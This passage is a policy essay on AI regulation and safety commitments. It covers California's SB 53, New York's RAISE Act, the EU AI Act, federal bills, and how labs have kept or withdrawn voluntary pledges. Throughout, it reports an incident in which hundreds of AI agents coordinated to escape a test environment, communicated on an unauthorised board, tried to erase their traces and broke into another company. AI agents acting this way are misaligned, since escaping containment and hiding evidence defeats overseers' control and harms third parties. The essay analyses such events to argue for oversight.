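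Outsiders can also check whether a company is obeying a rule, if the rule gives them access. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, bases much of his case on the Hugging Face incident. *The people building the most powerful AI* (Carson, 2026) describes two later reports on it, one by OpenAI and one by the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The reports cover a series of incidents from May to July that ended with hundreds of agents working together to escape their test environment. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board and tried to erase the traces.

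METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI let them, and OpenAI set the timetable and the limits. Carson wants the law to require companies to report such incidents, including those in internal testing, and to preserve the logs. He also wants guaranteed access for auditors, alongside government examiners, and binding standards for the riskiest internal tests. His argument is persuasive because the break-in became known partly through its victim, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed the earlier weeks of incidents.

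People who bear a risk have a claim to help decide how large it may be. Rogelberg (2025), in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*, reported that Amodei himself is "deeply uncomfortable" with a small group of AI leaders deciding the technology's future. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the research group EleutherAI, made a similar point in 2024 with a comparison to oil companies. According to Pringle, he said that it was not the oil companies' job to solve climate change, and that governments had to stop them from causing it or at least make them pay for the damage. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want rules that give a voice to civil society and to the people whom AI affects.

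Legislation gives people that voice only imperfectly. In a poll by the news service Transformer, voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown, but Transformer also expects AI money in the 2028 campaign to far exceed what was spent in the midterms (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). People in other countries bear the same risk but cannot vote for Congress. Still, American voters can remove a legislator who ignores them, a power they don't have over the head of an AI lab.

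### What existing laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Act protects employees who report dangers and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

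SB 53 makes a company's safety framework binding, but the company still writes it. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, and the two sides disagreed about what the framework's wording meant. Because companies can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, they have a reason to word them vaguely.

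The Act's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face break-in caused neither. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' attempts to erase their traces might qualify, since OpenAI was testing them for hacking, not deception. In calling for mandatory incident reporting, Carson overlooks the Act's existing reporting duty, though a lab could plausibly argue that the duty did not apply here. Ziosi (2026) observed in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out the law will matter beyond the state, and those choices include how it settles these questions.

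New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed would have banned developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the text close to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

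The EU AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, companies that release a new general-purpose model in the EU have had to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw one. After four months, it is too early to judge how willing the Commission will be to use these powers.

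| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission |
| Can the enforcer stop a release? | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

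In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI was taking in about $1 million in revenue every twenty minutes. At that rate, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $800 million. A Californian lawsuit could still hurt a lab through bad publicity and by exposing internal documents, but the fine itself would be the sort of expense that Giorgos Tsetis dismissed as a line item.

### Amodei's model: aviation

In June 2026 Amodei called for federal rules much stronger than the state laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he first explained why Anthropic had until then asked mainly for transparency. He accepted the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. He also cited the Collingridge dilemma, that people can seldom foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to manage. Rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have produced useless paperwork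 and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made labs disclose what they were doing, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's similar SB 315. The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview persuaded him that the dangers were now definite enough for binding rules.

He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would have to test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. Labs would also have to protect their models from theft and report incidents promptly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO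 says government should block dangerous AI* described these ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was then seriously considering.

A government that can block a model could abuse that power, and Amodei asked for protection against political favouritism. The administration's hostility to Anthropic gave him reason to worry. But the administration has been blocking models without a statute. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that fears about cyberattacks had forced officials to improvise regulation twice that summer, first for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If a law named the permitted grounds for blocking a model, a lab could cite it in court when it thought officials were punishing it for other reasons.

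### Whether officials know enough

Musk's doubt about officials' technical understanding applies to any regulator of this kind, but judging whether a model has passed a test takes less knowledge than building the model. Governments can also hire technical experts, as the UK's AI Security Institute did. Its staff caught Anthropic and OpenAI models misbehaving online in August.

Musk's own remedy, a week or two of review by competitors, would bring in plenty of expertise but also a conflict of interest. A rival gains by finding a fault that delays another company's model, whether or not the fault is serious. If the same few labs review one another several times a year, they may also learn to go easy on each other. Competitors could usefully suggest what to test for, but someone without a competing product should decide whether the model has passed.

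By mid-July Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis had each published a plan for regulating frontier models. In *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) found that all three wanted independent tests before release and a single body to set standards and restrict access to dangerous models. They disagreed about how much power the government should hold. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, while Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body.

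A regulator can be strong even if the industry it oversees funds it. American stockbrokers pay for the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises and fines them. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most of the authority's rules. For AI companies, joining a standards body without such backing would be another voluntary commitment.

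Amodei's aviation model also shows the risk of relying on a company's own experts to regulate it. The FAA let Boeing's employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would be even more tempted to rely on the labs' staff, because the labs pay far more than any government and so attract most of the specialists.

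Testing before release also has limits that expertise cannot remove. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that nobody can predict at certification every setting in which a model will work, or what it will do with tools that do not exist yet. It proposed continuously evaluating models in real use, with rules about harm and duty of care like those that govern doctors and drivers. This is a good reason to keep monitoring a model after release, but it does not justify dropping the earlier test, since doctors and drivers also have to pass an examination.

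### Regulatory capture

Critics responded to Amodei's June essay with accusations of regulatory capture, as Axios had predicted. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued that his fears would conveniently crush Anthropic's competitors. His November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside the company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

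The laws passed so far show little sign of capture, if capture means shutting out small rivals. Most of SB 53 does not apply to start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue. Such a threshold also answers David Sacks's objection about fixed costs, but the higher legislators set it, the more smaller models they exempt. VandeHei and Allen noted that safety advocates have long worried about these models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

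Anthropic's conduct in October gave more support to a different version of the charge, that an incumbent will ask for a weak rule in order to avoid a strong one. Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarised its terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

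- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

- Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The labs could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

- The law would override some state AI laws.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals the company had been advocating since June. The bill looks narrower than Amodei's essay, in which he wanted the government to be able to block "unacceptable risks", even if they were not imminent, and counted automated research among the dangers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress, and that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous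 model than it already was.

SB 53 uses thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage to define the dangers that a lab must assess and disclose, while Anthropic's draft uses the same figures to limit what the government may stop. The Hugging Face agents broke into another company and did little damage. If a lab wanted to release a model that had done this, officials under the draft could block it only by showing that a disaster on that scale was imminent.

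A high threshold protects labs from arbitrary bans, and Anthropic has faced one. The payment clause is harder to defend. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and a strict agency could lose a customer to a laxer one even though its fee didn't depend on the rating it gave. The government could avoid this problem by choosing each lab's evaluator and billing the lab.

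Six weeks later Amodei asked for more than the draft contained, including the power to block training. His change of position suggests that the risk of regulatory capture is a reason to examine the text of each proposal. Rejecting everything a lab supports would be a mistake, because labs could then defeat any rule by endorsing it.

### Three bills in Congress

Federal proposals became stronger during 2026. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the sponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer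 bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would have set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers.

By early December Congress had three serious proposals. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte's name on it. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy had first outlined it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues called it a remarkable shift that none of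 the three would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a lab needs for release | No binding federal safety standard, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government approval | Must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
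| Tests before internal use | Not a stated feature | Not a stated feature | Yes |
| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |

FRONTIER looks like the least burdensome of the three for labs, but a power to block without fixed standards would leave much to officials' judgment, so a lab could not easily tell in advance what would make its model too dangerous. MONITOR would require a licence for each release, which Hashim and colleagues think would formalise the administration's current practice. But a release licence, like Huang's advice not to ship, would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

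SAFE AI comes closest to covering that case, since government evaluators would test models before a lab used them internally. The evaluators would also face OpenAI's containment problem, but at least a second group of people would have looked at the test environment. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a lab's models gain capability, or how much computing power and other inputs go into them. The office could require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect forbid a lab to automate it completely. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which is meant to fill some of the gaps in ordinary lawsuits.

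None of these bills is law, and Congress has a poor record of acting on such proposals. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had a "kill switch" bill from John Kennedy, a safety bill from Josh Hawley and a proposal by Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. Senators told Stanciuc that none of these was moving (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

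Most of the duties in SAFE AI would begin 18 months after passage, or in July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. If a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year, as Amodei warned in September, most of the rules would take effect long after the danger arose. The bill partly deals with this delay by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Legislators can also write the duties in general terms and let an agency update the technical standards, which is how aviation rules keep up with new aircraft.

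The slowness of legislation is a strong reason for executives to act first, as Altman says he is willing to do. It gives much less support to Huang's claim that new laws are unnecessary. If legislators need two years to produce a rule and first wait to see whether self-restraint works, the rule will come two years after self-restraint fails. An executive who wants to avoid the delay could support a bill now and follow its terms before it passes.

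### Chinese labs

An American law would not control what a lab does in China, and opponents of regulation argue that it would give Chinese companies the lead. How much this matters depends on the danger. Rules to prevent accidents like the Hugging Face break-in are worth having even if only one country adopts them. American rules can also apply to foreign companies that want American customers. The EU AI Act already applies to any developer that offers a model in Europe, wherever the developer is based. But a regulator can do much less about a Chinese model that people have already downloaded.

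China also regulates its own companies. Since 2023 it has required security assessments of many public chatbots, though with a strong emphasis on political content. Americans can't tell from those assessments whether a Chinese lab is controlling its agents or limiting automated research.

The objection is much stronger against rules on pace. In November Amodei suggested that a lab should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If American and Chinese labs each needed six months to produce a new generation of models, a 90-day wait would stretch the American cycle to nine months. In 18 months the American labs would produce two generations and the Chinese labs three, which would erase a one-generation American lead. If a shortage of advanced chips slowed the Chinese cycle to nine months as well, the American labs would keep their lead. The real effect of a wait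 would probably be smaller, because a lab could do other useful research in the meantime, but the example shows why Amodei combines slower development with strict controls on exporting chips to China.

*Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress must act, not just the states, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. California can fine a lab, but only the federal government can sign a treaty and run a system of export controls.

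The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would let either government warn the other that an AI agent had escaped, but not check how fast the other's labs were training their models. Without a way to check that, American legislators are unlikely to delay their own labs for long.

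## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary safety commitments

Promises are also hard to check inside the United States. American labs have made public safety commitments since 2023, and outsiders have mostly had to rely on the labs' own publications to judge whether they kept them. The responsibility to keep these commitments is moral. Whether labs do so matters for Jensen Huang's claim that AI needs no new laws, because without new laws the public would depend heavily on promises like these.

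### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), to share what they learned about risks, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They also promised to reward people who reported flaws, mark AI-made audio and images, publish reports on major new models, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered the same ground.

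The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They answered each question for all 16 companies from what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately and agreed on about three quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest.

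The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Meta and Amazon each scored 67%, Nvidia scored 50%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. The highest average was 92%, for marking AI-made audio and images, but it was inflated because companies that made no such models automatically got full marks. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

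The 53% average understates the frontier labs' record because it includes companies such as Salesforce and Adobe, whose main business is not frontier AI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the trade body of the largest developers, averaged 74%.

These scores also measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that protected its model weights well but didn't disclose this would have scored zero, and companies have good reasons not to reveal their defences to potential thieves. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

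The study cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because it has no scores from before 2023 and none for companies that never signed. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices fitted the commitments better. If they are right, the early signers' higher scores reflect what they were already doing more than any effect of the commitments.

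### Seoul and the published frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that defined when a risk became intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that point, it would not develop or deploy the model. This is close to Huang's rule that a company should stop if its product is unsafe, but it also requires the company to define "unsafe" beforehand.

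Most signatories published something in time, but several did not, including Mistral in France and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in China. Elon Musk's xAI produced a draft just before the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but missed that deadline and published one in August 2025. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have adopted frameworks similar to the one Anthropic released before the summit.

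AI companies' safety frameworks are weak by the standards of older industries. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve of them against 65 criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries where failures can kill many people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best practices of all its rivals would have scored only 52%. The standard is severe, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to learn how their machines fail, but companies could close the gap between 35% and 52% by adopting practices from one another's frameworks.

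The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, asks independent experts to grade AI companies on safety. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies, including Meta and xAI, grades in the D range. No company got more than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. The institute is a campaign group, so it may have chosen questions that disadvantage the companies. However, Wang and colleagues used a different method and also ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google above Meta.

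None of these ratings tests whether a company would abandon a model it could not make safe, which is the most important part of the Seoul promise. No lab has publicly said that it has had such a model.

### OpenAI's 20% for alignment research

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on this work over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike.

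Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That month Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received anything close to the 20% OpenAI had pledged and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team after ten months, saying it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures showing how much of the pledge it kept.

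The promise itself was ambiguous. By Kahn's account, it was never clear how OpenAI would spread the 20% over the four years. The pledge also did not grow with the company. In a hypothetical case where OpenAI used 100 units of computing power in the first year and tripled its use every year, it would use 4,000 units over four years. Alignment research would get 0.5% of that total if the pledge meant a single budget of 20 units, or 2% if it meant 20 units every year. Many people who read "20%" in 2023 must have pictured a fifth of OpenAI's effort, which is far more than either reading provides in this example.

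If Kahn's sources were right, the ambiguity does not excuse OpenAI, because they described a team that received less than it was promised almost from the start. But the ambiguity shows why a promise to provide a share of something should state the total and give a figure for each year. Anyone could then have seen within twelve months whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, and the public would not have had to wait for Leike's resignation to hear about it.

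### Google's late model report

Google's dispute was about the timing of its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the 2023 commitments, Google had promised to publish a report, including safety test results, on every significant new model. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to paying customers on 25 March 2025 and to everyone within days. It published the first report on the model, which was six pages long, about three weeks after the launch.

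Google said the release was experimental and that it published such reports when a model became more widely available. Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter that August accusing the company of violating its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

The 2023 commitments set no date for the reports, so Google could defend its reading of them. Its reason is weaker on safety grounds, because "experimental" describes a company's plans for a product, and a model that anybody can use is equally dangerous whatever the company calls it. OpenAI also relied on a label when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model.

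A three-week delay probably harmed nobody, but the company that owed the report also decided which releases needed one, and a company in a hurry will tend to decide that its release doesn't. Legislators can largely remove that choice by specifying when reports are due and which models need them, as California's did in SB 53.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of any lab, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments, such as putting stricter safeguards in place if a model became able to help people make biological weapons. Anthropic originally said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer.

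After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found four lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists. One round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and this omission can make a model look safer than it is. Few companies volunteer such a list, though Anthropic again judged the seriousness of its own lapses, concluding that none had posed more than minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

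In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in its stricter safeguards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee bent on stealing a model's weights. The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the dangers these safeguards were meant to address. That may be true, but Anthropic made the change just before it first applied the safeguards to a model later that month.

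The largest revision came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 removed the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it could no longer tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models had appeared before they ended. Second, the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. Finally, some of the safeguards planned for later models were beyond what any single company could achieve. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that the highest of its security levels, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

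The collective action problem underlay these reasons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest revision, argues that if the company stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up its promise because of a conflict it expected but had not yet faced.

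The promise was already weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but the second, from October 2024, let it do so whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI similarly wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Williams and Freund also argue that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

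Some people who at first disliked the change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ended up mostly in favour of it, because they would rather a lab admit its limits than leave in place a commitment it would not follow. Others were angrier. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some have concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything.

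No public evidence shows that Anthropic ever refused to make a pause that its old policy required. It withdrew the promise to pause before it had to keep it, which is better than breaking it in secret. But a promise to pause matters when pausing would hurt the company, and others can rely very little on a promise that the company can withdraw as that situation approaches. Anthropic also let outsiders believe that the promise was firm, as Williams and Freund complain.

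Three narrower promises replaced it:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.

- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, it will match their safety and delay until it does.

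- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

The first promise applies when Anthropic has a comfortable lead, and the second applies when all its rivals are careful, so a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the second. Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation Dario Amodei fears most. If both labs in the hypothetical two-lab race adopted this policy word for word, they could keep racing without breaking it, because neither would be clearly ahead or have evidence that the other was being careful.

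Much also depends on what counts as "highly capable". A model meets the definition if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress. In November 2026 METR, which had seen the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The policy's measure is similar, but it covers capabilities overall and uses progress made without much help from AI as the baseline. Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been reached. In July it had already ruled out one case, in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays level because other factors slow it.

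### The pause that no promise required

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said the company would wait longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart; six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

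Reports disagreed about what Anthropic had paused. Ortutay described a delay to training, whereas Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic may have done both, but holding back a release is a different sacrifice from delaying training, since the lab can still use the model itself. A release pause is also easier to verify, because outsiders can see whether a model is on sale but have to take the lab's word for when a training run began.

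Amodei presented the delay as a choice to meet a higher standard and did not say that the policy required it. The delay is therefore a good example of self-restraint, but weak evidence about whether promises bind companies. It may also be evidence that criticism works, since Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the announcement came as people in AI safety, once the company's closest allies, were increasingly attacking it.

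Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after its stock market debut had raised $81 billion. One day's trading is weak evidence, and shareholders might react differently to a year-long delay, but the rise makes it harder for an executive to claim that investors would not accept even a short pause.

### What the promises achieved

Voluntary frameworks have changed what some labs do. Anthropic says its policy forced it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, because it could not have met its own standard without them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies built similar filters. OpenAI also paused training in August 2026, partly in response to its own framework. Frameworks are supposed to work this way, by making a lab decide what would worry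 it before it has a product to sell.

Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it calls non-binding, and grades itself on them. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders who compete for its rewards combined, by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results from April to September. Unlike OpenAI's 20% commitment, the goal had a date and a method of measurement. Other goals were less demanding. One required the company only to launch some ambitious security research projects, which it did.

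The frameworks' largest effect has been on legislation. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all call for a framework like the one Anthropic had tried voluntarily. Legislators could see that the practice was feasible, and companies that already followed it had less reason to oppose a law. Wang and colleagues also note that nobody undid the voluntary 2023 commitments when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

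This history supports the weak claim that executives should act before the law does. It gives less support for replacing the law with promises, because the practices that lasted best are the ones legislators made compulsory. For example, California law now requires Anthropic to publish a safety framework, while the company can drop its promise to pause with its own board's approval.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

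The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. In June 2026 the president signed an order on reviewing frontier models that Fortune (2026) described as a voluntary collaboration with the labs. He had cancelled an earlier signing because he disliked the draft and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

On 29 September Trump signed an accord at the White House with Amodei, Huang, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Each company would put "robust internal controls" in place, hire an independent outside auditor to assess whether they worked, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord's remaining step was internal monitoring (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech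 Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). The controls should also protect against AI gaining unintended access to systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), which is roughly what went wrong in the Hugging Face incident.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He said that about ten people would watch over it and that, after consulting the industry, he would soon name someone to oversee it. According to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), he also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Yet the signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps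 into laws" over time. Huang, who signed the accord, had told an audience two weeks earlier that no new laws were needed.

The outside auditor makes the accord better than the 2023 commitments, which had no checks. After studying those commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended promises that were precise, suited to each kind of company, and verifiable by the public, for instance through a report six months later. The accord falls short of this advice. "Robust" is not precise, and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed the same text as the labs. If the signatories followed the advice about reporting anyway, their first reports would be due at the end of March 2027.

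Nine weeks into the accord, there is little evidence of compliance, and no audit report under it appears to be public. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry, but he had promised to admit the evaluators before the accord existed. Zuckerberg had likewise announced in August that Meta's board would review safety. So far, the accord mostly repeats commitments its signatories had already made.

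The Paris Call of 9 November is broader and looser. France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands backed it, along with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Canada's Cohere, according to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The companies promised ways to shut down their systems, outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but accepted no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text is too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) classes the text as a diplomatic statement, so it has no more legal force than the companies' earlier promises.

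In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree on the need for a clear and predictable regulatory framework and do not offer the call as a substitute for law. They also commit to developing common methods for evaluating frontier models, but less than four weeks later it is too early to look for results.

| | Signatories | Main promises | Who checks | Result so far |
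|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16 companies | Red-teaming, security, public reports | Nobody officially | Average of 53% on published evidence |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish a framework, abandon a model that cannot be made safe | Nobody officially | Most published a framework, some late or not at all |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Trump and the leaders of six companies | Controls, monitoring, outside audit, board committee | Outside auditors and a planned committee of about ten | No public audit reports known |
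| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Shutdown mechanisms, outside testing, incident alerts | No enforcement body | Too early to tell |

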